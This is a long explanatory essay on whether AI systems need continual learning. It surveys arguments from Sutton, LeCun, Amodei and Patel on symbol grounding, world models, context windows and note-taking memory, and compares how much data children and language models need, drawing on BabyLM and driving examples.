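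The lab's first research post is about noise. Standard training methods attribute each error to all of a network's weights, so the network also learns from errors that were due to chance. NetworkIDBD credits only signals that help to predict something. In the lab's own tests, it found the real pattern where a standard method failed, according to The Next Web's *The father of reinforcement learning is leaving Carmack to build his own AI*. Sutton also has a method, continual backpropagation, for keeping a network able to learn.

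The company wants to build an agent with a trillion weights that learns and plans on 20 watts, about the power a human brain uses. Javed admits that this is impossible today, since just storing a trillion weights in memory would probably take more than 20 watts. He expects it to become possible in five to ten years. In support, Sutton calculates that if efficiency doubles every 18 months, it improves a hundredfold in ten years, so the agent would have to run on 2,000 watts now. To reach 20 watts in five years at the same rate, it would have to run on about 200 watts now. Neither of them described a system that comes close.

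### Words and the things they refer to

The argument from grounding starts from a different question, which the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad raised in *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990): how could the symbols inside a computer mean something to the computer itself, and not only to the people who read them? He imagined someone trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary that explains Chinese words only in Chinese. Every definition leads only to more symbols. A person who already speaks another language might eventually work out what the words mean, but someone learning Chinese as a first language never would.

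Harnad's solution was to connect a basic set of words to perception. A learner who can pick out horses and stripes by sight can then understand "zebra" from the description "a horse with stripes", and will recognise the first zebra she meets. So only some words must be learned through direct contact with the world, and the rest can be learned from language. His account requires the learner to perceive and sort things, but not to pursue a reward or to go on learning for ever.

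Emily Bender and Alexander Koller applied a similar argument to language models in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020). They imagine two English speakers who live on separate desert islands and send each other messages through an undersea cable. An octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands and knows no English, but it is excellent at finding patterns, and in time it can predict how each person will reply. One day it cuts the cable and answers in place of one of them.

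The octopus handles small talk well, and when the remaining islander describes a coconut catapult she has built, general praise is a good enough reply. Then a bear attacks her, and she asks how to defend herself with some sticks. According to Bender and Koller, the octopus cannot help because it does not know what a bear or a stick is. They define meaning as the relation between an expression and what the speaker intends to communicate by it. By this definition, a system that sees only expressions cannot learn meaning, however much text it reads, because it has no access to what speakers intend.

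This argument has been a poor guide to what models can write. Bender and Koller gave the plea about the bear to GPT-2, a language model from 2019, and got useless replies. Current models give sensible advice. The octopus had only two people's chatter to learn from, whereas a large model was trained on many descriptions of bears, sticks and what people do with them. This does not disprove the claim about meaning, since good advice does not prove that a system understands it. But that claim does not help an employer predict which tasks a model will fail at.

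Bender and Koller restricted their argument to systems trained on the form of language alone, so it does not cover models that also learn from images. Experiments on grounding and on robots are needed to find out how much perception adds to what a model can do.

An essay in The Gradient argues that a complete definition of AGI must include physical problems such as repairing a car or untying a knot. Patel's definition covers only knowledge work, so a model could meet it without being able to do such tasks.

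### Models that predict the physical world

Yann LeCun, who co-wrote the Dupoux paper, has made a detailed proposal for giving machines this kind of contact with the world. In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), he argued that an agent needs a *world model* that predicts what will happen next and what would happen if the agent took a given action, so that it can compare plans before carrying one out. He also points to how much data a small child takes in through its eyes.

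Most of the pixel-level detail in the next video frame is unpredictable and useless to such a model. A driver needs to know that the car ahead is braking, not how each leaf beside the road will move. LeCun therefore has the model turn each scene into a more abstract description and predict the next description instead of every pixel. V-JEPA, a family of video models, works this way. Dupoux and colleagues report that it captures physics better and transfers quickly to robots.

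LeCun and Sutton both criticise language models' reliance on text, but they disagree about what should replace it. LeCun expects most learning to come from watching, and in a 2016 talk he compared reinforcement learning to the cherry on a cake. Sutton considers action and reward the basis of intelligence.

They do agree that an agent has to plan with a model it has learned. Sutton said on the podcast that AI has no example of this yet, though he suspected somebody would find a counterexample. Dupoux and colleagues describe one, DeepMind's MuZero, which learned its own simulation of Go and of video games and used it to plan its moves. Javed makes the narrower claim that no system plans with abstractions it has discovered itself, like the private names athletes give their moves.

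### A toddler with a new toy

Dupoux, LeCun and Malik try to combine learning by watching and learning by acting in one design. They start with the example of a toddler with a new toy, who may play with it at random, copy another child, follow an adult's instructions, or stop and imagine what else she could do with it. She switches between these without being told when.

Their design has three parts. *System A* learns from observation, by predicting one part of what it perceives from another. *System B* learns from action, by trying to increase the expected reward. *System M*, for meta-control, controls which of the two learns or acts at a given moment, and on what data.

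Suppose the toy is a box with a lever that turns on a light. The toddler has never seen it, so System A predicts badly. System M receives only a few summary signals, such as the size of the prediction error, how uncertain the system is, and whether the body is tired or in pain. It does not process the picture of the box. When the error is large, System M starts System B exploring, with the error as the reward, so the toddler does whatever produces surprises. She hits the box, shakes it and eventually pulls the lever. System A learns from these attempts that the light comes on after she pulls the lever. Once the light no longer surprises her, the reward for pulling the lever fades, and she tries something else.

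Now another child opens a hidden drawer in the box. System M directs the toddler's attention to the other child, and System A learns from watching. But she sees the other child's hand from the outside, and to open the drawer herself she needs commands for her own muscles. Dupoux and colleagues call this the *retargeting problem*. She can solve it by aiming for the same result in her own way, or by learning how other people's movements correspond to hers. Either way she has to practise, so System M returns control to System B. When she falls asleep, System M shuts off her senses and muscles while the other systems go on learning from stored memories.

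Each system makes up for a weakness of the other. System A gives System B a compact description of the situation, which matters because a robot or an animated body can have 200 to 300 ways of moving. System B gives System A better data through actions such as turning the head or lifting a cup, which also help to show what causes what.

On this view, a laboratory that trains a language model already uses both systems, but in a fixed order. Pretraining is System A, the reinforcement learning that follows is System B, and engineers do the work of System M.

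No one has built the whole design, which the paper calls a blueprint. Separate pieces exist, including programs that reward themselves for novelty and programs that choose between reacting and planning. System A needs data from useful actions, System B needs good perception to act usefully, and System M needs reliable error signals from both. The paper proposes copying evolution, with an outer process that improves the starting state of all three systems over many simulated lifetimes. That could take an enormous amount of computing, since every step of the outer process includes whole lifetimes of learning.

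They also want System M to stay fixed during an agent's life, like an instinct. They admit that this may seem extreme, because people pick up new ways of learning from their culture, for example at school. They reply that a fixed controller can still support learning from language and imagination. Sutton's architecture has no such fixed part.

### The cost of trial and error

Anyone who wants machines to learn by acting has to explain how to handle the mistakes the machines will make. Dupoux and colleagues grant that System B, their name for learning by acting, is "notoriously sample-inefficient" and may need huge numbers of attempts at even a simple task. They add that it works poorly when there are many possible actions and needs a precise reward, which ordinary life rarely provides.

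AlphaProof generated about a thousand proofs for every human proof it started from, which was possible because a failed proof uses only computing time. A student nurse cannot learn to dose insulin through that many mistakes, because they would harm patients. Silver and Sutton accept that experience in the physical world takes time, and give the example of a new drug, which still needs real trials. They say this could slow AI that improves itself, but it would slow their own agents just as much.

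World models can reduce the amount of real-world trial and error an agent needs, because it can practise inside its own predictions. Watching first also helps, because it leaves fewer actions worth trying. Text could serve the same purpose. In Dwarkesh Podcast's *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview*, Patel argues that imitation complements reinforcement learning and can give it a starting point. Sutton made a similar point to Sequoia Capital, saying that prior knowledge and learning "should be friends". If both are right, text can help an agent avoid the worst mistakes without much trial and error, and the argument for learning from experience is about what should come after learning from text.

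### Consequences that language models already meet

Language models no longer learn only by imitation, since reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards lets them learn from whether the programs they write work. Silver and Sutton see this as support for their view. They cite a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek that developed problem-solving strategies through reinforcement learning, and agents that operate a computer through the same screen a person uses.

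In mathematics and programming, a proof checker or a test can evaluate what generative AI produces. Sutton's argument of June 2026, as reported in The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Rich Sutton founds Oak Lab…*, is therefore hard to accept. He argued that generative AI cannot make real discoveries because it cannot evaluate its own outputs. On the podcast, he acknowledged that mathematics is a special case, because its rules specify exactly what each step does.

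The same training weakens the octopus argument, at least for code. Bender and Koller considered a system that learns Java by reading code, and conceded that it would have partial grounding if the code included tests pairing inputs with outputs. A model that runs its own programs has much more grounding because it gets the results back, though it has nothing comparable for the feel of a swollen ankle.

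Most of this learning still ends when the developer releases the model. Javed mentioned one exception, the programming tool Cursor, which updates its code-completion model on data from many users at once. He accepts that this is continual learning but considers it inefficient, because a user who wants to teach the model something specific has to compete with what it learns from everyone else. He and Sutton also want learning to continue where nobody has prepared a task or a test. Researchers who expect current methods to be enough can also cite AlphaProof, because it did all its learning on problems that a program could check.

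## The view that text, long context and more training will suffice

Anthropic's Dario Amodei is the best-known person who thinks current methods may be enough. In August 2025 he said there was "some evidence" that continual learning was less difficult than it seems, as Transformer reported. He went further in Patel's February 2026 interview, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, saying that broad training and learning within the context window "may just be enough" for what he calls a country of geniuses in a data center. He wasn't sure, but he expected these methods to achieve a large part of it.

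Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, says in *Contra Dwarkesh on Continual Learning*, his reply to Patel's first essay, that AGI already exists and that continual learning as Patel describes it does not matter for the progress of AI. He calls it a "nerd snipe", a puzzle that clever people cannot leave alone. He compares the industry to aircraft builders who have stopped trying to build a bird and are turning the Wright brothers' aeroplane into a Boeing 737. He expects systems based on language models to learn continually, though not in the way people do.

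The strongest case for this view combines four claims. Text records other people's experience, so a model can gain much of that experience without living through it. Training uses data inefficiently, but a developer pays for it once and then uses the result billions of times. A context window may become long enough to hold months of work, with the rest stored in notes. Training on enough different tasks may also teach a model how to learn new ones. Patel accepts that models know a great deal and that it makes sense to train a common skill once, so he and the optimists disagree mainly about long context and training on varied tasks.

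### Experience at second hand

A nurse may see a rare drug reaction once in her career or never, while a model can read published case reports of it from hospitals all over the world. Amodei says models already know more than he does about samurai, baseball and electronic filters, and that this breadth alone may be enough to make them better than people at everything.

Models can also learn some reasoning this way. A case report often describes the symptoms and test results before it gives the diagnosis. To predict the diagnosis, the model has to use those findings, so it gets some practice at the inference as well as learning the answer.

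The main objection is that text leaves out tacit knowledge and most of what happens on an ordinary hospital shift, which nobody writes down. Training on more published material will not supply either. A model may therefore contain far more information than a new employee has on the first day, but none about the ward where that employee works.

### Thinking without senses

The grounding argument claims that words mean nothing to a system that has never perceived anything. If that is right, a model cannot inherit experience from text. The philosopher David Chalmers disputes the argument in *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?* (2023), where he defends the possibility of a "pure thinker", a being that can think without ever having had senses. Avicenna, a Persian philosopher, explored a similar idea in the eleventh century when he imagined a man who comes into existence floating in the air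 and feels nothing, but still knows that he exists.

Chalmers argues that a pure thinker could also think about mathematics. It might lack some concepts, such as what red looks like, but it could still think. He concludes that a language model's lack of senses does not prove that it cannot think or understand. His argument is about what is possible, so it leaves open whether training on text actually produces a thinker.

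Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière deal with meaning more directly in *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023). They point out that people use "grounding" for five different things:

- *Referential grounding* connects an internal state to the thing in the world that it is about.
- *Sensorimotor grounding* connects it to perception and action.
- *Relational grounding* connects words to other words.
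- *Communicative grounding* is the common understanding that speakers establish in a conversation.
- *Epistemic grounding* connects words to stored knowledge, such as a database.

According to Mollo and Millière, whether a model's words are about anything concerns only referential grounding. They rely on theories in which an internal state represents something if it carries information about that thing and has the function of doing so. Selection, through evolution or learning for example, can give it that function. The people who wrote the training text were in contact with the world, so a model's internal states can carry information about the world through what those people wrote. Fine-tuning on human preferences can then supply the function, because it favours answers that are accurate as well as likely.

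They conclude that a system needs neither senses nor a body for referential grounding, and that having both would not guarantee it. For example, a model that matches photographs with captions might learn only which pixels tend to go with which words.

The human raters are the weak point. If they prefer a confident false answer to a hesitant true one, training rewards the model for sounding right. Using a program to check the results avoids this problem, but only for tasks where a program can do the checking. Anyone who shares Bender and Koller's view that meaning depends on what a speaker intends will also want to know whether a model intends anything. Even if Mollo and Millière are right, only experiments can show how well a model trained on text handles physical problems.

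### Paying for training once

Amodei admits that models need far more data than people and calls this a "genuine puzzle", but he guesses that it doesn't matter. He attributes the difference to evolution, which has already connected the regions of a newborn's brain to its inputs and outputs, whereas a model starts with random weights. He therefore places pretraining somewhere between human evolution and human learning, and in-context learning between long-term and short-term human learning.

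Patel gives the economic version of this argument in his June 2026 essay, although he rejects its conclusion. A developer can spread the cost of training over billions of sessions, so the important factor is how much the model learns from its data within each session. If training costs a billion dollars and people use the model ten billion times, the training cost is ten cents per use.

This works for skills that many people need, but not for the biologist's slides in Patel's earlier example, because her laboratory has nobody to share the cost with. Patel adds that Cursor's code-completion model, which does keep learning from its users, gets over 400 million requests a day and learns from them only which edits programmers accept.

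The low cost of training per user therefore does not help with a skill that only one employer needs. The model would have to learn that skill from a few examples in its context window.

### Six months in a context window

Employers often say that a new employee is not worth the cost for the first six months. The optimists propose putting those six months of experience into the model's context window. Harrington, Saxena and colleagues (2026) write in *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* that the field now largely treats continual learning as a matter of managing context.

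Amodei describes in-context learning as a slightly weaker, shorter-lived form of on-the-job learning. He points out that a million-token window is already large, since he would need days or weeks to read a million words. At 250 words a minute, it would take about 67 hours. He sees only engineering obstacles to longer windows, namely training models on longer inputs and finding enough memory to run them.

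Amodei's best example is programming. A new engineer may need six months to understand a company's code, whereas a model can read the code into its context window and start work. He says that users of Claude Code seldom complain that it lacks a year's experience at their company, and that some of Anthropic's engineers no longer write code themselves. This shows that frozen models can do a lot of skilled work, though the evidence is not independent because Anthropic sells Claude Code.

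Patel replied that programming is a special case because the code itself serves as a memory. He is right that few other jobs leave such a complete record. But even in programming, reading the code is not the same as getting to know it. Snorkel AI, which sells training data, quotes Asawa, a researcher who works on a test of continual learning. He says a person stops exploring the same code after a task or two, while a coding agent explores it again in every session.

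It is also unclear how many tokens six months of work would take up. Patel suggested 10 million to 100 million in the interview. That might cover the documents and messages, but not everything the employee sees. Six months at 40 hours a week is just over 1,000 hours, so a video record of all of it would take about a billion tokens at Patel's rate of a million tokens an hour. Much of that would be useless, but a new employee doesn't know beforehand which parts will matter.

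The window also takes up computer memory. For every token it has read, a standard model stores intermediate results, called the *KV cache*, which it uses when it produces later tokens. Patel gives a figure of 320 kilobytes per token for Llama 3 70B, an open model from Meta whose weights take up about 140 gigabytes. At that rate, the cache would grow as follows:

| Tokens in the window | Memory for the cache |
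|---|---|
| 1 million | 320 gigabytes |
| 100 million | 32 terabytes |
| 1 billion | 320 terabytes |

Each user with a different history would need a separate cache. Patel concludes that a model cannot just keep adding to its context. But newer designs store less per token, and some compress everything they have read into a state of fixed size. *Why we need continual learning*, from the venture capital firm a16z, describes work on such models that aims to keep an agent coherent for about 20,000 steps rather than 20. These designs save memory by discarding detail, so they have to keep the right details.

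Patel told Amodei that context windows had grown from 2,000 to 128,000 tokens between 2020 and 2023 and had stayed at roughly that size since. This understates the progress, because several companies offered windows of one to two million tokens by January 2026, according to Transformer. Patel's other complaint, that models get worse on very long inputs, is more serious, because a longer window helps only if the model can use what is in it.

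### Notes for the next session

The blog post *Prosaic Continual Learning* describes how a model could use notes to keep what it learns from one session to the next. At the end of each task, the model writes short *memories*, such as the company's preferred language, which stay in the context window permanently. It also writes detailed documentation of what it did and learned, and saves this in files that it can search in later sessions when needed.

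The post uses invented numbers to show how long this could work. The model has a window of a million tokens and reserves half for the current task. It does ten tasks a day and writes 1,000 tokens of memories for each, so it fills the other half in 50 days. If it needs only 1,000 new tokens a day, the space lasts 500 days. By then the developer will have released a new model, which can take over the notes and shorten them.

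Products already keep notes like these, but the notes often don't work well. To write a useful one, a model has to identify which information comes only from the current session and what a fresh copy would need. The copy then has to recognise when the note is irrelevant. Pathways AI's *Coasean economics of agent swarms* criticises Claude for ending an answer about fruit flies by explaining how they relate to the user's job search.

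*Prosaic Continual Learning* proposes to train this ability with reinforcement learning. The model does a task and writes its notes, and new copies then use them on further tasks. With the penalty written as a separate function, the reward is

$$R = f(r_1, \dots, r_n) - g(\ell_1, \dots, \ell_n, L)$$

where $r_i$ is the score of copy number $i$, $\ell_i$ is the length of its memories, and $L$ is the size of the context window. The function $f$ combines the scores, and $g$ is a penalty that discourages long memories. As a rough guess, the post suggests that 89% of the further tasks should be similar to the original, 10% should be quite different, and 1% should be identical. The different tasks teach the model to ignore notes that don't apply. The proposal came without an experiment, so nobody can tell from it how much better the notes would become.

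One advantage of notes over changes to the weights is that a company can give its notes to each new model it adopts. If it had trained its lessons into its own version of a model instead, it would have to repeat the training for every new model.

The post admits that notes give a model information but do not make it more capable. Users have to wait for the next release to get a more capable model. But new releases improve skills that many customers need, and are unlikely to make a model better at recognising cells on one laboratory's slides. Notes will not help much either if the biologist can't describe how she recognises the cells. She could save labelled pictures as examples, which is the best answer this view has to Patel's saxophone lesson, but this would not work for skills that depend on practice rather than on seeing examples.

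A reader made a similar objection in the comments on Lambert's Interconnects post, writing that if someone discusses a subject with a model every day for a month, the model will remember some of the conversations but perform no better than a new copy. Someone who appears to be Lambert replied that developers don't need to update the weights, because models can learn in context. Experiments can test this disagreement.

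### From many tasks to new ones

When Patel asked Amodei why companies drill models on office software, Amodei answered that the purpose is not to cover every skill, and compared the approach to the change from GPT-1 to GPT-2, two early OpenAI language models. GPT-1 learned from a narrow collection of mostly literary text and did not generalise well to other kinds of text, while GPT-2 learned from a broad sample of web pages and generalised much better.

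He remembers giving such a model a list of house sizes and prices that it had never seen. It continued the pattern, in effect doing a simple statistical calculation. As developers move from mathematics competitions to programming and then to many other tasks, he expects reinforcement learning to develop in the same way.

Amodei also says that scores in reinforcement learning rise roughly with the logarithm of training time. If $T$ is the training time, then

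$$\text{score} \approx a + b \log T$$

where $a$ and $b$ are constants, so every doubling of training time adds about the same number of points. This shows that more training helps with the kind of task being tested. It doesn't show that training on mathematics helps a model run a shop. Amodei says Anthropic already sees "substantial generalization" from tasks that a program can check to tasks that it can't, but he gave no figures. What doubt he has left concerns tasks that are hard to check, such as planning a mission to Mars or writing a novel.

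Patel's main objection is that success on short tasks may not carry over to long ones. The way risk accumulates over time is a better reason to worry about this than Amodei's remark on long inputs. If an agent has a 1% chance of making a fatal mistake in each hour of work, it will finish an eight-hour task about 92% of the time, but a 1,000-hour task only about once in 23,000 attempts.

People also make mistakes on long projects, but they succeed because they notice most of those mistakes in time. Short tasks can teach a model to notice a failed test, but they give it little practice in noticing that a decision made months earlier was wrong. Training on tasks that last for months would give it that practice, but each attempt would take months and use computing power that could have gone to many shorter tasks.

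So far, models have kept getting better at longer tasks, as Patel himself says, which is a good reason to take the optimists seriously. Pathways AI is more doubtful. It argues that efforts to make reinforcement learning generalise beyond easily checked tasks have had little success. It also argues, from impression rather than measurement, that models still have worse judgment than an intern in many areas of software engineering.

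### Douglas's prediction for 2026

Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, predicted on the No Priors podcast that "continual learning gets solved in a satisfying way" in 2026, according to gu-log's *Anthropic Researcher's Bold 2026 Prediction* (2026). As of early October 2026, with less than three months left, the prediction has not clearly come true. After the Hugging Face incident in July, Pathways AI still described continual learning as "entirely explicit", meaning that software puts text files into the model's context.

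In May, Infobae's *La nueva apuesta de exinvestigadores de Apple y Google* (2026) reported that a start-up called Trajectory had raised $15 million to build AI that learns from use. Trajectory adapts open models to each client and periodically retrains them on their mistakes. This is closer to on-the-job learning than a file of notes is, but a person can usually avoid repeating a mistake later the same day, without waiting for the next round of training.

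Douglas's prediction is hard to judge because "satisfying" could mean very different things. Good notes might satisfy a company that wants its model to remember its customers, but they would not satisfy Bing Liu, a computer scientist who wrote a textbook on continual learning. He told Transformer that a system with human-level learning would have to collect its own training data from new experiences, work out what problem it was solving, and add what it learned without overwriting old memories.

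Amodei told Patel there was a good chance that a single model would learn on the job within "the next year or two", but that AI could earn trillions of dollars a year without that ability. His position will therefore be largely unaffected if the prediction fails.

### What would refute the view

Amodei did make one testable forecast. Patel asked when he would be as happy with an AI video editor as with a human one, if each had worked with him for six months. Amodei guessed one to three years, or between February 2027 and February 2029, and put the odds at about 50/50. He was at least 95% confident that it would happen within ten years.

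An employer could test this. Several new editors and several copies of a frozen model would do the same job for six months. The copies would have the longest context window and the best note-taking system available, and they would get the same feedback as the editors. Judges would then compare samples from the first and last weeks without knowing who had done the work.

One poor result would not refute the view, since its defenders could reasonably expect the next model to do better. But the employer could repeat the experiment with several generations of models, each with a longer context window and broader training. If the models kept finishing well behind the human editors because they improved much less over the six months, longer context and more training would not be enough for this kind of work. The result would be most convincing if another copy of the same model caught up with the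 editors when its weights were updated from the same feedback.

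## Why people need so much less data than models

The human editors in such an experiment would have a large advantage, because people learn from much less material than models do. The size of the advantage depends on what we count. A child gets hundreds of thousands of times fewer words than a language model, but about as much data as the model, or more, if we include everything the child sees.

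### Counting words

*Increasing The Performance of Cognitively Inspired Data-Efficient Language Models via Implicit Structure* (2023) cites an estimate that children hear 2 to 7 million words a year, or 24 to 84 million by the age of 12. The organisers of BabyLM, a yearly competition to train models on about as much language as a child hears, round the upper figure to 100 million. In *Bridging the data gap between children and large language models*, Frank (2023) estimates a wider range, from about 100,000 words a month in surroundings with little speech up to about a million.

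Developers train large models on far more words than a person hears. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, lists 14.8 trillion tokens for DeepSeek-V3, 36 trillion for Qwen 3 and 40 trillion for Llama 4 Scout. A token averages about three quarters of a word, so 40 trillion tokens are about 30 trillion words, or about 300,000 times as many as a 12-year-old has heard.

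Part of this gap could come from how researchers test children and models. Children usually get simple tasks and a lot of help, while models get hard reasoning problems. But Frank expects a gap to remain under fairer tests, since adults pass most of the tests that researchers give to models, despite having encountered far less language than models have.

### Counting bytes

Yann LeCun's count starts from the eyes. Le (2025), in *Model Distillation*, copied out the calculation. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, or 57.6 million seconds. Each eye sends signals to the brain through about a million nerve fibres, and LeCun assumed that each fibre carries 10 bytes a second:

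$$2 \times 10^6 \text{ fibres} \times 10 \text{ bytes/s} \times 5.76 \times 10^7 \text{ s} \approx 1.15 \times 10^{15} \text{ bytes}$$

He compared this with a model trained on 10 trillion tokens at 2 bytes each, or 2 × 10¹³ bytes. The child's total is 58 times as large.

*Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* corrects three of the inputs. Measurements on guinea pig retinas suggest about 10 *bits* per fibre per second, an eighth of LeCun's figure. The two eyes see mostly the same things, so the essay counts them as 1.2 eyes instead of two. The largest open training sets have also grown to 40 trillion tokens. With these inputs, the four-year-old and the model have received almost the same amount of data, about 8.6 × 10¹³ and 8 × 10¹³ bytes. LeCun's more recent version, as reported in The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT*, also gives them equal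 amounts, roughly 10¹⁴ bytes each.

The result still depends on how one measures text. A token takes up two bytes on a disk, but most tokens are partly predictable from the ones before. The essay estimates that a token carries only about 4 bits of new information. By that measure, the child is ahead again by a factor of about four.

The two counts lead to opposite conclusions because words are a tiny part of what a child takes in. At 2 bytes a token, the 100 million words that a 12-year-old has heard would fill about 0.27 gigabytes. By the corrected estimate, the same child's eyes have sent the brain about 300 terabytes, or about a million times as much.

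The word count therefore leaves out nearly all of a child's experience. When a father says "cup", his daughter can see the cup, watch him fill it and reach for it herself, but all this adds only one word to the count. The byte count includes the whole experience but gives every byte equal weight. At the corrected rate, an hour of looking at the ceiling adds 5.4 gigabytes, far more than all the speech the child will hear before adolescence. LeCun replies that this kind of repetition lets a system learn to predict what it will see. The byte count also leaves out the images and video that many models now train on.

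### Testing the one-millionth figure

In another essay from June 2026, *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel gives the numbers behind his estimate that models are a millionth as sample-efficient as people. He estimates that people hear and read about 2,000 words an hour, or about 200 million tokens by adulthood, while developers train the best models on tens to hundreds of trillions. A training set of 10 trillion tokens would be 50,000 times the human figure, and it would take 200 trillion to reach a million times.

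The table compares several people with a model trained on 40 trillion tokens. The first three rows use the estimates from Frank and BabyLM, converted at three quarters of a word per token.

| Person | Tokens taken in | The model's multiple |
|---|---|---|
| 20-year-old who grew up with little speech and no books | 40 million | 1,000,000 |
| 12-year-old, BabyLM's estimate | 133 million | 300,000 |
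| 20-year-old who reads two or three books a week | 530 million | 75,000 |
| Adult, Patel's estimate, words only | 200 million | 200,000 |
| Adult, Patel's estimate, all senses | 10 to 100 billion or more | 4,000 or less |

A million is therefore at the top of the range for words, and far too high if sensory experience counts. Patel mentions the estimate for all the senses but does not think it explains why people learn so efficiently.

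A bigger problem is that all these figures measure only how much data people and models receive, not what they learn from it. The model has some knowledge of medicine, law and programming in dozens of languages, which no 20-year-old has. A fair test would give both learners the same amount of data and compare what they learned.

### Training models on a child's share of words

BabyLM, a competition that began in 2023, comes close to such a test. Entrants train a model on at most 100 million words, or 10 million in a smaller category. The standard 100-million-word collection contains 29 million words from transcripts of conversations with children, 26 million from children's stories and 20 million from film subtitles. The rest is mostly simplified Wikipedia articles and recorded dialogue. Entrants may also build their own collection.

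Much of the testing is about grammar. The model gets two sentences that differ in one way, such as "the keys are here" and "the keys is here", and passes if it assigns the correct one a higher probability. The table shows the best models up to 2025. "Speech to children" is the share of such speech in the training data, which Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon (2026) calculated in *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax*.

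| Year | Model | Main idea | Speech to children |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | ELC-BERT | Each layer of the network can draw on all earlier layers | 11% |
| 2024 | GPT-BERT | The model predicts both the next word and words hidden in the middle | 10% |
| 2025, 10 million words | AMLM | Training hides words the model finds hard more often than easy ones | 0% |
| 2025, 100 million words | Simple Diffusion | A similar method of hiding words, in a diffusion model | 29% |

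According to *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025), the first winners outperformed Meta's Llama 2, a large model trained on about two trillion tokens, on the competition's tests. This suggests that models don't need most of the extra text in large training sets to learn basic grammar. But Bazin and colleagues find that models trained on about as much text as a child encounters generally still do worse than people on grammar tests.

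The models also get more practice than children do. In the first two years of the BabyLM Challenge, entrants could train their models on the data as many times as they liked, because people can return to their memories. More passes improved the results, and *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge* (2024) reports a strong correlation between the amount of computation and the score. The organisers have since limited entrants to ten passes, so a model can still train on a billion words, counting repeats, while a child hears 100 million once.

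*Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) reports a more important failure. The organisers wanted to replace some of the fine-tuning in their tests with simple prompts, but found that models trained on so little data could not reliably learn from examples in the prompt. They cite earlier research in which the internal mechanism for this kind of learning developed only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. Frank points out that even children who hear very little language can learn a new board game from an explanation. So the amount of language a child hears is nearly enough to teach a model grammar, but not enough to teach it how to learn new things quickly.

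*BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Gul, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) announced that the 2026 competition would add a category for models that learn English, Dutch and Chinese. On FriendliAI, a site that hosts models, one entrant claims an average score of about 45 to 47, against 38.86 for the best baseline. The organisers have not confirmed this score.

### Sixty-one hours of one child's life

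In *Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child* (2024), Wai Keen Vong and colleagues trained a small network on 61 hours of video from a camera that one child wore on his head at intervals between the ages of 6 and 25 months. They also trained it on transcripts of what people said to him. The network learned to match each utterance with the images from the same moment.

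They then gave the network a word and four pictures, and it picked the right picture about 62% of the time, where guessing would give 25%. A fairly ordinary network can therefore learn the names of many everyday objects from about 1% of a small child's waking hours, without any built-in knowledge of language. However, these were mostly words for things one can point at, and the child had helped by turning his head towards whatever interested him, so the object people were talking about was often in the middle of the picture.

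BabyLM entrants have had less success with images. Since 2024, the competition has had a category in which half the words come with pictures, such as photographs with captions. No entry beat the organisers' own models in the first year, and Charpentier and colleagues report that models trained on both text and images were still difficult to train in 2025. These results show that adding pictures does not automatically reduce the amount of text a model needs. They do not rule out that seeing helps with learning language, because captioned photographs are a poor substitute for what a child sees.

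### Twenty hours behind the wheel

Driving seems to show an even larger gap. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel writes that a teenager can learn to drive with about 20 hours of practice. Waymo's driverless taxis have covered about 200 million miles, and Tesla's customers have driven about 10 billion miles with its supervised self-driving software. At an average of 30 miles an hour, Waymo's total is about 6.7 million hours, or 330,000 times the teenager's practice, and Tesla's is about 330 million hours, or 17 million times the teenager's practice.

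But the teenager already knows how objects move, what a pedestrian is likely to do and how to steer a bicycle. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* describes learner drivers as "fine-tuned on driving after a roughly two decade-long pretraining run". Sixteen years at 14 waking hours a day come to about 82,000 hours. Counting those hours, Waymo's real miles are only about 80 times the teenager's experience, and Tesla's about 4,000 times. Patel's estimate, which also includes the 16 years, is a thousand to ten thousand times. Tesla's figure is within that range, and Waymo's is too if one includes its billions of simulated miles.

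Even these lower ratios exaggerate the difference. Companies collect miles because they have cars on the road, whether or not the software needs them all. They also need the software to drive more safely than a newly qualified teenager. And the software has to run on a computer inside the car, which limits the size of its network, and a smaller network may need more data to reach the same skill. Tesla's current computer has 16 gigabytes of memory, enough for about 32 billion weights, while the brain has roughly 150 trillion synapses, the connections between nerve cells.

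Steven Byrnes, whose argument about immigrants Patel borrowed, replied in the comments on the essay. He agreed that the 30 hours usually quoted for learning to drive leave out the teenager's life experience. But he argued that if that experience were the whole explanation, a company could train a general learning program on the equivalent of 18 years of games and videos, give it 30 hours in a car and get a competent driver. That would be much easier than what Waymo and Tesla have done, so he concluded that nobody has such a program.

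The essay's author answered that there was a 60% chance that a much larger version of an existing program, with about two years of varied driving experience, could learn to drive as well as a person. That would be impressive, but two years of continuous driving is about 17,500 hours, almost 600 times what the teenager needs. Childhood explains what the teenager brings to the first lesson, but not how the brain turned a childhood without driving into such good preparation for it.

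### A head start from evolution

Researchers offer four main explanations for why people need so little data. Evolution may give them a head start, their senses may supply much more information, they may choose better experiences to learn from, or the brain may have a better way of learning. All four could be partly true.

Evolution has shaped the brain for hundreds of millions of years, and some psychologists think infants are born with basic ideas about objects and other people. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* describes an experiment by Dubey and colleagues (2018) that showed how much such assumptions matter. They asked people to play a simple video game with ladders, keys and monsters, then disguised the objects so players could not recognize them. The time to finish rose from under 2 minutes to over 20. Most of the disguises hardly affected a learning program that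 started without human assumptions and played a smaller version of the game.

This shows that people learn new games quickly because they already know a lot, but not where they got that knowledge. People might have evolved to expect things to fall, but players must have learned during their lives that keys open doors.

The human genome also limits what people can inherit. It has about 3 billion letters, each one of four, so it could hold at most about 750 megabytes, whereas the weights of the largest models take up terabytes. Patel therefore thinks evolution cannot have stored anything like a trained network in the genome, but may have found good settings for learning, including what the brain finds rewarding.

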